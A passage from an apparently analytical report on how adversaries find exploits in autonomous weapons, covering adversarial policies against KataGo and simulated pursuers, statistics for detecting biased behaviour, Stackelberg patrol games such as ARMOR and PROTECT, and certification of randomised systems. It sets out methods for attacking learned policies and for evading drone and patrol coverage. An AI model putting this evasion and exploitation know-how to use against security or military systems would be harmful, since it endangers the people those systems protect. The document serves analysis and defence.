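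Weapons are usually used alongside other weapons and people, whereas KataGo played alone. A second aircraft may cover the direction in which the first is weak, and a supervisor may stop an attack that looks wrong. But KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed close to 100% until just before it lost, so a supervisor relying on that estimate would have had no warning.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires tests against adaptive adversaries. A tester could meet part of that requirement by freezing a weapon's policy and training an opponent against it in simulation, as Gleave and Wang did, and reporting how often the opponent won and how long it had trained. That win rate would be more useful to a commander than one against ordinary opponents. It would still be a lower bound on how badly the policy can be beaten, and it would apply only to the conditions the simulator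 reproduced.

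## How much contact an adversary needs to find an exploit

How soon an enemy finds an exploit depends mostly on its access to the system. An army facing a new munition might have a working copy, or only some wreckage and a few witnesses. These are the main kinds of access, from most to least useful.

| Access | What the adversary can do | What limits him |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen software | Run the policy as often as he likes, read the numbers inside it and calculate which small changes in its input would change its action | His simulator may not resemble the battlefield |
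| A captured unit he can query but not open | Feed it any situation and record what it does | He can't see why it acts as it does |
| A similar system | Practise on it, then try the results on the real one | An exploit may not carry over |
| Repeated engagements | Try tricks on the real system and keep those that work | Each encounter gives one trial, often at some risk |
| Distant observation | Record where the system goes and when | He rarely knows what it was responding to, and can't test anything |

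### Practising against a copy

Wang and colleagues trained Go adversaries that could query KataGo's network but not read its weights, like an army that can test a captured munition but not open it. They measured training compute in days of work by a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017. KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 such days.

| Adversary | Processor-days | Share of KataGo's training | Win rate |
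|---|---|---|---|
| Early-passing trick | 20 | 0.13% | 99.9% against KataGo without search |
| Ring attack, early version | 750 | 4.7% | 65% against KataGo examining 4,096 positions a move |
| Ring attack, later version | 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% against the same |
| Ring attack, strongest version | 2,223 | 14.0% | 96% against the same |

The attack that needed the most computation would take a hundred such processors about three weeks. The first version of that adversary to beat KataGo playing without search took only 164 processor-days, according to Tseng and colleagues.

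The number of games is a bigger obstacle, and because of it no army could train an adversary this way by fighting the real weapon. The ring adversary trained on 1.01 million games, less than 2% of the 56.6 million that KataGo had played against itself, and the early-passing adversary trained on about 92,000. An enemy who met a munition 100 times a day would need nearly 28 years to reach 1.01 million encounters and two and a half years to reach 92,000. These figures understate the contact needed, because the adversary also queried KataGo's network many times while choosing each move.

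An adversary can sometimes repair an exploit with less training than it needed to find it. After KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version examining only 32 positions a move. After another 1,155 processor-days of training, about half the original amount, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network examining 4,096 positions a move.

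### Practising on a similar system

An exploit learned on one system works less well on another. Wang and colleagues tried the ring adversary, with no further training, on two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary still predicted its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo.

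Exploits don't always carry over between versions of the same program. As the early-passing adversary specialised in beating the newest version of KataGo, its win rate against an older version fell to about 22%.

The human player who repeated the ring attack by hand did much better, and even beat a top-ranked program after giving it the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs. The trained adversary had learned one way of playing against KataGo, whereas the player understood the weakness and could adapt to each opponent. Finding an exploit the first time takes great effort, but people who hear about it may then need very little contact with the system to use it.

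### Fighting a system that is hard to see

*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested attackers who had no copy of the system they were attacking. Teams of pursuers had learned to chase faster prey around a flat simulated arena. The attackers controlled the prey and knew how many pursuers there were, but often could not see them. They trained a separate policy for each number of pursuers a prey might see, shared experience among these policies, and switched between them during the chase.

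The pursuers' performance score combines how often they caught the prey with how often they collided with it. The attack cut this score to 52% of its normal level when pursuers vanished from view at random, 56% when the prey could see only a limited distance, and 59% when a forest hid everything inside it. With the more demanding of the two learning methods, training the prey took about 46 minutes on average, compared with 32 hours for the pursuers.

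The attack still worked when the prey never saw a pursuer. The trained prey mostly fled to the edges of the arena at full speed, which requires little knowledge of where the pursuers are. But a comparison with hand-written pursuers suggests that the prey had learned something specific to the learned pursuers, not just how to run away well. In one test, the learned pursuers caught the trained prey 58% of the time, compared with 90% for simple scripted prey. This advantage did not carry over to the very different hand-written pursuers, which caught the trained prey 31% of the time and the scripted prey 26%.

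Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two simulated environments and assumed repeated interaction with the target. Even the blind prey received a score for every chase, which an enemy on a battlefield may not get.

### Counting moves from a distance

An enemy who can only watch is limited to learning habits. Statistics can tell him roughly how long he has to watch.

Consider again the program that plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An observer wants to know whether it plays rock more than the one third of the time that an even player would. Over *n* rounds, an even player's share of rock has a standard error of √(⅓ × ⅔ ÷ *n*), which measures how far it typically strays from one third by luck. Statisticians commonly treat a gap of 1.96 standard errors as evidence of a real difference, because luck alone produces one that large only about one time in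 twenty. The program's bias is 0.4 − 0.333, or 0.067, and it equals 1.96 standard errors when

*n* = (1.96 × √(⅓ × ⅔) ÷ 0.067)² ≈ 190

After 190 rounds, however, the observer still has only an even chance of detecting the bias, because the program's own share of rock also varies by luck and will fall below 40% about half the time. To have an 80% chance, he needs a margin of 0.84 standard errors at the program's true odds:

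*n* = ((1.96 × √(⅓ × ⅔) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) ÷ 0.067)² ≈ 400

The number of rounds needed to detect a bias grows with the inverse square of its size, so a bias half as large takes about 1,600 rounds. A large bias takes far fewer. If the border drone goes to the first sector 70% of the time instead of 25%, a smuggler has about an 80% chance of detecting the bias after eight draws, or two hours of watching.

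An adversary needs only a handful of rounds to find an exploit in a deterministic policy for a simple game like rock-paper-scissors. A player who chose each move at random with equal probability would open with five identical moves only one time in 81, so an opponent who sees five rocks in a row can be fairly sure the next move will be rock. However, the adversary has to see each relevant situation at least once, so some of the fixed responses of a weapon that responds to thousands of situations could stay hidden for years.

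An opponent can also profit before he is sure which move the program favours. If he assumes it is the most common move so far, he will be right about 60% of the time after 30 rounds and about 80% after 100. If he is wrong, he loses at most £0.10 a round. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that, in simple games, the observed frequencies of a player's moves converge on the true odds if the player's strategy doesn't change. But the paper finds that existing methods can fail to model even an unchanging player in small games with hidden information, which resemble war more closely.

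A poker experiment gives some idea of how much an adversary can gain by watching an opponent. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trained a program to adjust to its opponent at Leduc, a miniature form of poker, using up to about 375 hands of history. Against twelve flawed opponents, the program won an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard betting unit) a hand more than an optimal player did. A fully informed player could have won about 0.46 more, so the program captured less than a quarter of the available gain.

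Most of the gain came from the weakest opponents. The program gained 0.821 a hand against a wildly aggressive opponent, but did 0.058 worse than optimal play against the opponent closest to optimal, and 0.171 worse against one that called slightly too often. It had also practised on 50 opponents whose flaws the researchers had generated in the same way as those of the test opponents, an advantage that few enemies would have.

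### From rounds to days

An enemy can realistically learn a system's biases on the battlefield if it sees enough comparable encounters before the owner changes the policy. Encounters are comparable when the system faced roughly the same situation and had the same choice to make. The times below show how long an enemy would need for an 80% chance of detecting each bias, at hypothetical rates of contact.

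| Comparable encounters a day | Fence drone that favours one sector (8 needed) | Program that favours rock (400 needed) | The same program, when half the observer's records are random errors (1,600 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 days | 13 months | More than 4 years |
| 10 | 1 day | 40 days | 5 months |
| 200 | About an hour | 2 days | 8 days |

Ma and colleagues expect makers of drones and robots to leave policies unchanged for several months or even years. At ten encounters a day, that would often give an enemy enough time to detect a bias as small as the rock player's.

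Imitating a whole policy takes far more data than detecting one habit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that needed tens of millions of recorded steps to imitate simulated robots, and they expect Go to need more. A drone that adjusts its controls ten times a second takes ten million steps in less than twelve days of flight, and fifty drones would take that many in about six hours. But an observer would also have to record what each drone sensed, and most of the record would show drones flying straight through empty sky.

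### What speeds learning up or slows it down

An adversary can learn from more encounters when units are identical and reports are pooled. If forty crews each see ten launches of the same munition, no single crew has enough evidence to detect the rock player's level of bias, but the intelligence officer who collects their reports does. Vignard (2017), in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a UNIDIR paper mainly about cyber attacks, warns that a flaw shared by every copy of a weapon may go unnoticed for longer if the weapon is autonomous, because its operators are further away. But armies have a reason to share code, since different programs are harder to make work together.

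An adversary can practise on open-source parts without capturing anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop an exploit on an open-source system and then use it against a closed one. Peng and colleagues describe earlier research in which attacks transferred easily between different types of network trained for the same task, but they had not tested whether their own attack would transfer.

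Two weapons from different makers may also share a weakness if both makers started from the same model. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula for shared failures in software security that also works for weapons. If two systems mishandle fractions *a* and *b* of the situations they meet, then

share that both mishandle = *a* × *b* + covariance

The covariance measures how much two drones' failures overlap beyond chance. Suppose each drone mishandles 5% of situations. If their failures are unrelated, they fail together in only 0.25% of situations, and an exploit that works on one has a 5% chance of working on the other. If they share a base model and fail together in 2.5% of situations, that chance is 50%.

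Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models, which found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of the programs and broadly the same errors from every model. He hypothesizes more broadly that models with common origins will fail together when they write, defend and test code, but his evidence concerns only software. Drones built on the same vision model could plausibly fail together too, but someone would have to measure whether they do.

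Errors in an adversary's records slow him down by making the bias look smaller, which is why the values in the table's last column are four times those in the column before it. Rare situations also slow him down, since one that arises once in fifty sorties takes fifty times as many sorties to study as one that arises in every sortie. Losses distort the record too, because the crews who misjudged a munition are often dead and the reports come mainly from those it missed.

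Changing the policy makes old records less useful. In one test by Ma and colleagues, pursuers drew from a pool of policies. This barely affected attackers who had practised against the whole pool. When attackers had practised against only a third of it, the attack usually weakened, by 43% in one case, but became slightly stronger in a few.

### Whether a real enemy could gather enough data

Sceptics can point to the million games behind the ring attack, the poor results against unfamiliar programs, and the poker program's losses against nearly optimal players. KataGo may be their best evidence. It had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did.

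Other evidence suggests that an adversary can find an exploit with less contact. The attack that made KataGo pass early took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a human player needed only game records to learn an exploit. North Vietnamese gunners learned to predict the B-52s without a copy of the system they faced.

The two sides are largely describing different weaknesses. The B-52s followed a habitual route that observers could learn by watching the raids. KataGo's blind spot appeared only in positions that its opponents almost never created, so finding it took a deliberate search through enormous numbers of games. Enemies who meet a fielded weapon often will probably learn its habits in days or weeks, but they usually won't find its hidden failures until they obtain a copy or something close to one.

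That protection is weaker for munitions than for aircraft that return to base. A munition that fails to explode usually lands on the enemy's side, so an army that fires thousands of them should expect the enemy to recover some intact.

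## Randomised patrols and the game theory behind them

An enemy who watches a patrol for long enough will learn how often it does each thing. The patrol's commander can't prevent this, but she can choose odds that help him as little as possible even if he knows them exactly. Game theorists call a set of odds over possible actions a mixed strategy, and a single action, such as guarding the airfield, a pure strategy.

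*Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the first security game, in which one player hides and the other searches. The systems that police and coast guards have used since 2007 use a different model, the Stackelberg game, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and then chooses his best response. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader is a defender with fewer patrols than targets, and the follower is an attacker who watches before he strikes. The attacker can work out the chance that a patrol will be at each target, called its coverage probability, but he doesn't know where the random draw will send the patrol on the day.

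### One patrol, two sites

Suppose one patrol protects an airfield and a fuel depot but can guard only one each day. A successful attack is worth 10 to the enemy at the airfield and 4 at the depot. An attack on the guarded site always fails and gains nothing, and an attack on the other site always succeeds.

If the patrol always guards the airfield, the enemy attacks the depot and gains 4. If the commander instead flips a fair coin each morning to choose which site to guard, the enemy attacks the airfield, succeeds half the time and gains 5 on average. The coin flip is unpredictable, but it is worse for the commander than the fixed routine.

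Let *c* be the probability that the patrol guards the airfield. An attack on the airfield gains 10(1 − *c*) on average, and an attack on the depot gains 4*c*. The enemy chooses whichever is larger. As long as the airfield is the better target, the commander can reduce his gain by raising *c*, and as long as the depot is better, she can reduce it by lowering *c*. She can do no more when the two are equal:

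10(1 − *c*) = 4*c*, so *c* = 10/14 = 5/7

| How often the patrol guards the airfield | Gain from attacking the airfield | Gain from attacking the depot | What the enemy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 days in 10 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 days in 7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Half the time | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the patrol guards the airfield 5 days in 7, the enemy gets 20/7, or about 2.86, wherever he attacks. The commander could publish these odds without making her position worse. Exploitability, the extra amount the enemy can gain over this minimum, is 2.14 for the coin flip and 1.14 for a permanent guard on the airfield.

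Patrolling each site on the right share of days is not enough if the days follow a rota, as with the drone at the border fence. To make the days random, the commander could put seven slips of paper in a hat, five of them marked "airfield", and draw one every morning. She would have to put the slip back each time, because if she left the slips out until the hat was empty, an enemy who had kept count would know where the patrol would be on the seventh day.

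Randomising fails if the enemy can see where the patrol is before he decides where to attack. He then strikes whichever site is empty, gaining 10 on two days in seven and 4 on the other five, for an average of 40/7, or about 5.71. The commander should instead leave the patrol at the airfield, which limits the enemy's gain to 4.

### From two sites to thousands of flights

The same reasoning covers more targets. To make every site worth attacking yield the enemy the same expected gain, *k*, the commander guards a site worth *v* to the enemy with probability 1 − *k*/*v*. She chooses *k* so that these probabilities add up to the number of patrols she has. If she must also protect a radar station worth 5, *k* is 3.64, and her one patrol should be at the airfield 64% of the time, the radar station 27% and the depot 9%. A shed worth 2 should get no guard, because even an attack certain to succeed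 there gains the enemy less than 3.64.

Guarding sites in proportion to their value is the right strategy for two sites but not for the three here. The airfield would get a patrol on 10 days in 19, and the enemy could gain an average of 4.74 by attacking it.

In practice, an attacker's gain rarely equals the defender's loss. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang et al., 2020) therefore gives each target four numbers, which are the attacker's and the defender's payoffs if the target is patrolled and if it isn't. In an example from *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai et al., 2010), a successful attack is worth 30 to the attacker and −20 to the defender, while a failed one is worth −10 to the attacker and 5 to the defender. If the target is patrolled with probability *c*, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking is 30 − 40*c*. If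 he can also choose not to attack, for a payoff of zero, he will do so once *c* exceeds 75%.

A computer can solve the general case one target at a time. It assumes that the attacker will choose target 1, then finds the best coverage for the defender that leaves target 1 at least as attractive to the attacker as any other. It repeats this for every target and keeps the best answer. If the attacker finds two targets equally good, then in the standard solution, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, he picks the one the defender prefers. The usual justification is that the defender can make him favour that target by changing the coverage very slightly.

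The number of possible rosters is a bigger difficulty, because ten air marshals can be put on ten of 100 flights in about 17 trillion ways. Jain and colleagues avoided listing them all. A hijacker's success depends only on whether his own flight has a marshal, so one probability for each flight is enough. They also allowed for several types of attacker, for example with a 20% chance that the attacker is a well-financed group and an 80% chance that he is an amateur. Games with many types of attacker can be very hard to solve, but the algorithm solved realistic games with thousands of flights and hundreds of marshals in under 15 minutes.

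### ARMOR, IRIS, PROTECT and PAWS

Milind Tambe's research group, then at the University of Southern California, built the best-known systems. The first was ARMOR, which police at Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007 to decide which inbound roads would have vehicle checkpoints and which terminals the bomb-sniffing dogs would patrol. The police had previously rotated the checkpoints and added some random changes. Jain and colleagues found that no checkpoint in the old schedules stayed on the same road two days running, so anyone who drove past one could predict that the road would be clear the next day.

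IRIS assigns air marshals to flights, and the Federal Air Marshal Service began using it on a limited scale in October 2009. *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes how officials use it. They choose which countries and airports to cover based on intelligence reports, then use IRIS to randomise coverage of international flights, so the random draw is only one step in the process. Officials kept no record of why they had chosen those destinations, which in GAO's view limited oversight.

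PROTECT plans Coast Guard boat patrols, and Boston has used it since April 2011. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) describes how each patrol leaves its base, visits a series of areas, performs a set activity in each and returns within a time limit. The software draws the route according to computed probabilities and picks the starting hour at random. In Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016), Tambe said that all the game theory applications were still in use and that PROTECT was running in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston.

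PAWS helps rangers find poachers' snares in places such as Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, which at one point had 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometres. Unlike the other systems, it has plenty of data, which rangers collect. One part of the software forecasts where poachers will set snares, another uses a game model to choose where rangers should spend their effort, and a third fits the patrols to the terrain.

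The group also planned ticket inspections on the Los Angeles rail system. Fare evasion matters much less than terrorism, but it happens every day, so the researchers could measure the results.

### What people measured and what models predicted

| System | Observed in use | Predicted in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Drug offences found at checkpoints: 4 in the 15 months before, 30 in 2008 | Three dog teams on computed odds do better than six teams on equal odds |
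| IRIS | Internal evaluation, with details kept secret | Equal odds achieve 81% of the defender's best reward in the largest region tested |
| PROTECT | A weekly pattern in patrols disappeared; mock attackers judged deterrence stronger | Equal odds do well only against attackers who choose at random |
| Los Angeles rail | Inspectors caught significantly more fare evaders than usual patrols did in a 21-day trial | |
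| PAWS | Ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas forecast as high-threat than in low-threat ones | |

The strongest case for game theory comes from simulations, but some of them partly assume their own conclusion. When Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR and IRIS with equal odds, their simulated attacker behaved exactly as the planning software assumed, so the computed odds could not do worse than equal ones. These results show how much a defender would gain if real attackers behaved that way. An and colleagues tested PROTECT more severely by planning for attackers of one skill level, then varying the simulated attacker from one who chose targets at random to one who nearly always chose the best. Equal odds worked well against the random attacker, but the defender's results worsened quickly as the attacker chose better. All these attackers still followed the same general model of choice.

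The field results compare the new schedules only with the old habits, not with a simple lottery, so any random schedule might have helped police who had just abandoned a rota find more drugs. The number of checkpoints also changed between the two periods, and Jain and colleagues warn against reading too much into the arrest figures. They decided against a long trial alternating old and new methods, partly because attackers would react differently to a strategy that kept changing.

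Boston's patrol records show that the old schedules had a pattern. Before PROTECT, visits peaked on one day of the week and fell sharply on another, and crews visited valuable areas often on some days and seldom on others. After PROTECT, the dip disappeared and the valuable areas got steady attention. The U.S. Coast Guard's own account agrees. Crews also began to report some illicit activity in the port, where there had been no such reports before. The mock-attack team had meanwhile given crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the software.

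The rail trial is the best experiment in the group, because inspectors used both methods over the same period and had many offenders to count. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), a review of research on software that deals with people, calls field evaluation a major open challenge until then. But fare evaders risk a fine, and few can have watched the inspectors as carefully as a terrorist might watch a checkpoint.

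The PAWS results mainly test its forecasts. Over eight months, rangers visited 27 areas that the model had rated as high or low threat. An earlier team found three sets of snares in a month in two rarely patrolled areas, more than in 91% of past months. These results are useful to rangers, but they are weak evidence on whether unpredictable patrols work, because they compare places rather than patrol methods.

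According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), the Transportation Security Administration had no data on the effectiveness of its air marshals. Sherman, a GAO director, told Congress in *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024) that the agency had since commissioned studies of deterrence, including one on how adversaries change their plans in response to the security they see. *Pure or Unstable*, a June 2026 theory paper on Stackelberg commitments, still draws on the early systems, citing publications from 2012 to 2016 on Coast Guard, rail and wildlife patrols.

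### Attackers who make mistakes or cannot watch

In the airfield example, it hardly matters whether terrorists and smugglers solve equations. The enemy's gains are exactly the commander's losses, so an enemy who is careless or has watched for too short a time still gets 2.86 on average. There is a 19% chance that the patrol will guard the airfield five days running. An enemy who saw only those days would conclude that the depot was always unguarded and attack it, but he would still get 2.86 on average.

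The enemy's mistakes matter when the two sides value a target differently. Suppose the depot is worth 20 to the commander, because its fuel supplies a hospital, but still only 4 to the enemy. If the enemy reasons perfectly, she can guard the airfield 70% of the time. The enemy then expects 3.0 from attacking the airfield and 2.8 from attacking the depot, and so attacks the airfield, where her expected loss is 3.0. But an enemy who misjudges such a small difference may attack the depot, where her expected loss is 14.

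PROTECT's designers dealt with this by using a quantal response model, in which attackers usually choose better targets but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of attacking target *i* is proportional to e raised to the power λ*U*, where *U* is the attacker's expected payoff from that target. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he approaches perfect reasoning. An and colleagues planned for λ = 1.5. At that value the enemy in the example attacks the depot about 43% of the time, and the commander's average loss is about 7.7. If she guards the airfield 58% of the time instead, the depot becomes clearly unattractive and her loss falls to about 4.6. Against a perfect reasoner, however, she would now lose 4.2 rather than 3.0.

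An and colleagues tested the idea in an online game. Participants saw eight gates, the reward and penalty at each, and the exact odds that one of three guards stood behind it. They won or lost ten cents a point. In all seven sets of payoffs, odds based on quantal response gave the defender a better result than odds that assumed attackers reasoned perfectly, and the difference was statistically significant in five. *Human-Agent Decision-making* also reports that defenders did better when planners allowed for attackers' limited rationality. Volunteers playing for small sums are an imperfect substitute for a trained cell, and the value of λ for a real enemy is a guess.

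### Wrong values and broken schedules

The odds depend on what each target is worth to the attacker, which the defender has to estimate. Jain and colleagues relied on estimates from security officials. Errors in these estimates help the attacker, but less than one might expect. If the depot is really worth 6 to the enemy and the commander still guards the airfield 5 days in 7, the enemy attacks the depot and gains 4.29 on average. With the correct odds he would have gained 3.75. He would have gained 6 if the commander had always guarded the airfield and 5 if the commander had chosen by coin toss, so even the mistaken odds are better than either.

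Officials also need a way to supply thousands of estimates. For one test week, scoring 2,571 flights separately would have meant entering 10,284 numbers. Jain and colleagues instead asked officials to score general attributes, such as a flight's route or aircraft, which took only 114 numbers. This is easier to do and check, but an error in one attribute's score distorts the estimates for every flight with that attribute.

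An air marshal based in Los Angeles can board only flights from Los Angeles, can't take two flights that overlap, and must eventually return home. According to Sherman, guidelines in force in 2020 also limited most domestic shifts to ten hours and required at least 12 hours of rest. Each rule excludes some schedules, and an attacker who knows the rules can exclude them too. Planners therefore have to assign probabilities to complete legal tours, because the probabilities that look best for individual flights may be impossible to achieve with any legal tours.

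Crews also depart from the plan. If emergencies cut the patrol's time at the airfield from 71% to 60%, the enemy can gain 4 there, and the commander loses the whole benefit of randomising. A plan that makes several targets equally attractive is especially sensitive to such departures, because guarding any one of them less than planned gives the attacker a better option. In An and colleagues' simulations, the quantal response plan, which usually left only one weakest target, was more robust when crews strayed from the planned odds.

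On the Los Angeles railway, late trains and medical emergencies interrupted the inspectors so often that they couldn't follow their original schedules. The researchers replaced these fixed schedules with a plan that set out what to do next from wherever an inspector was, and this version succeeded in the 21-day trial.

### Whether the attacker really moves second

A Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker can observe the odds the defender assigns to each patrol. If he can't, the two sides in effect choose at the same time, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate concerns about whether the Stackelberg model is always appropriate.

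In the airfield and depot example, the commander doesn't need to know whether the enemy is watching. In equilibrium, she randomises only if he might attack either site, and he might attack either only if both offer him the same expected gain. That condition again gives 5 days in 7.

An and colleagues use a small game in which the difference matters. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
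|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both choose at once, the leader prefers top whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays left, so the leader gets 3. If she visibly commits to bottom, right becomes his better reply and she gets 4. If she commits to choosing by a fair coin toss, he still plays right and she averages 4.5. She can raise the probability of top to just under two in three before he switches to left, which brings her average close to 4.67. Commitment is therefore worth up to 1.67 to her here, but only if the follower can see it and believes it, because otherwise he will expect her to play top. Commitment can also serve as a threat, as with automated responses meant to deter, but a patrol commander who publishes her odds is only giving the enemy accurate information.

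A planner who doubts that the enemy is watching can check whether the two solutions agree. She needs to judge how much the enemy can see only if the solutions differ.

### People who distrust real randomness

Human schedulers are poor at producing random sequences, as psychologists have shown since the 1970s. They alternate too much and avoid repeats, which is why the Los Angeles checkpoints never stayed in the same place two days in a row. Software can draw the schedule at random, but people can make it less random afterwards by changing assignments that look wrong.

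Coast Guard staff complained to PROTECT's designers that the schedules kept sending patrols to one area and had included no patrol starting at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. The designers explained that the area was far more valuable than the neglected ones, and An and colleagues had to prepare a plain-language briefing on probability. The missing hours were what chance would produce. If 60 start times are drawn at random from 24 equally likely hours, each hour has about an 8% chance of never being drawn, so about two hours will be missing on average.

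Suppose the patrol commander dislikes seeing the airfield empty two days in a row and redraws whenever that happens. The patrol is then certain to be at the airfield after each day at the depot, and an enemy who has noticed can attack the depot the next day for a sure gain of 4. ARMOR let officers force or forbid particular checkpoints and warned them when their own rules caused an unlikely one. Jain and colleagues report that the officers chose not to modify its schedules. They did object to an early version because it told dog handlers exactly what to do at every moment and left them no room to react.

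### Patrols that have to travel

Each day's roster is drawn independently, but a drone has to fly from one place to the next, so its current position helps predict where it will be in a few minutes.

Suppose moving between the airfield and the depot is slow and the patrol prefers to stay put. A patrol at the airfield has a 90% chance of staying there the next day, and a patrol at the depot has a 75% chance. Over a year it still spends 5 days in 7 at the airfield. But an enemy who saw it at the depot yesterday knows that the airfield has only a 25% chance of being guarded today, so an attack there is worth 7.5 on average. If he saw it at the airfield, the depot has a 10% chance of being guarded, and an attack there is worth 3.6. The enemy averages 4.71 per attack. This is more than the 2.86 he averaged when the patrol's location was drawn independently each day, and more than the 4 he would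 get if the patrol never left the airfield.

A smuggler can exploit a drone that needs 15 minutes to move from one sector of a fence to the next, even if it turns at random. Someone who sees it arrive over the first sector at 2.00 knows that it can't reach the fourth before 2.45. The owner can add a second drone, fly faster, or choose a route that keeps the drone close enough to every sector to get there before a smuggler can cross.

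Researchers who study moving patrols consider how long an attack takes and how soon a patroller is likely to return, as well as average coverage. *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (2022) judges a patrol by how quickly it detects an intruder. An enemy who can trigger an alarm at a depot may draw the patrol away from an airfield, so the planner has to randomise the response to alarms as well as the patrol.

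Drones can also influence intruders they can't stop. Perrault and colleagues describe conservation drones that flash a light to warn poachers that rangers may be coming. In the best scheme they calculated, the drone always flashes when rangers are near and sometimes bluffs when they aren't. If rangers are near one time in five, and a poacher runs only when the light means at least an even chance of meeting them, the drone can bluff up to a quarter of the times when no ranger is near. If it bluffs more often, poachers who have learned the odds will ignore the light. The benefits they report come from simulations.

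Autonomous vehicles have some advantages over police officers in carrying out mixed strategies. Software chooses patrols according to the odds it has been given, doesn't avoid repeats, and can log each choice. A person will still be accountable if a random choice leaves an airfield unpatrolled.

Other parts of the method transfer badly to combat drones. The fielded systems used a list of targets whose values officials had written down, and were designed for one attack at a time by someone who couldn't see the current draw. A drone in combat meets an enemy who can see it, respond to its movements and may strike repeatedly, in more situations than anyone could list. Its designers would normally have to train a policy against simulated opponents and hope it learns good odds for its random choices, without the guarantee that comes from solving the game.

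Game-theoretic randomisation fits best where armies make schedules, such as when they decide which drones patrol which area on a given night, when they take off, and which way they return. The B-52 raids on Hanoi were this kind of problem, because planners had a short list of approaches and a day between raids.

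## Testing and certifying systems that act partly at random

Before an army can deploy a drone that chooses its moves at random, testers have to find out what it does, and an official has to accept the results. Both tasks are easier when a machine always responds to the same situation in the same way. If a deterministic drone turns away from a no-fly zone in a simulator, the tester knows it will turn away whenever it meets exactly that situation again, until someone changes the software.

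Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in aircraft, developers link each written requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code back to a requirement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on regulating AI, attributes people's trust in aircraft software to this method. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the method assumes that the same input always produces the same output, and that this output is either inside or outside the specified behaviour.

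Learned policies and random ones cause different problems for this method. A frozen neural network that always takes its highest-rated action gives repeatable results, but nobody can trace an action back to a written requirement, because training produced the network's internal numbers. A short hand-written program that chooses at random is easy to trace line by line, but a tester who watches it once learns little about what it will do next time. A drone that has learned to vary its moves at random has both problems.

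### What 3,000 clean trials show

A tester can certify, with a stated level of confidence, how often a random policy produces a given outcome, but not which action it will take. For example, she might want to show that the munition that searches for rocket launchers hits something else on fewer than one sortie in 1,000.

If the munition fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* clean trials, the tester works out how high *p* could be before such a record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

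(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the munition fails once during the trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 | About 47 |
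| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

If a munition gets through 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than one time in 1,000. This means that a munition with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or higher would pass the test at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the munition has a 95% chance of being safe.

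The trials also have to be independent. If testers fly 3,000 sorties over the same range in the same dry week, they will miss any fault that appears only in rain, however many sorties they add.

A good average can also hide a bad result in one setting, so testers need 3,000 trials without a failure for each kind of situation they make a claim about, such as a town at night. Twenty kinds would take 60,000 trials. If the tester wants to be 95% confident that all twenty claims are true at once, each needs a stricter bound of about 6/*n*, which doubles the total to 120,000. Hardly any army could fire that many munitions in tests, so most of the trials have to be simulated. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, likewise expect that an AI combat system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, and warn that a single field demonstration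 may not reveal its weak points.

### When an enemy chooses the situations

Testers cannot run separate trials for every situation an autonomous system might meet. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, traffic and threats could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. Running 3,000 simulated trials for each of a billion combinations, at one trial a second, would take about 95,000 years.

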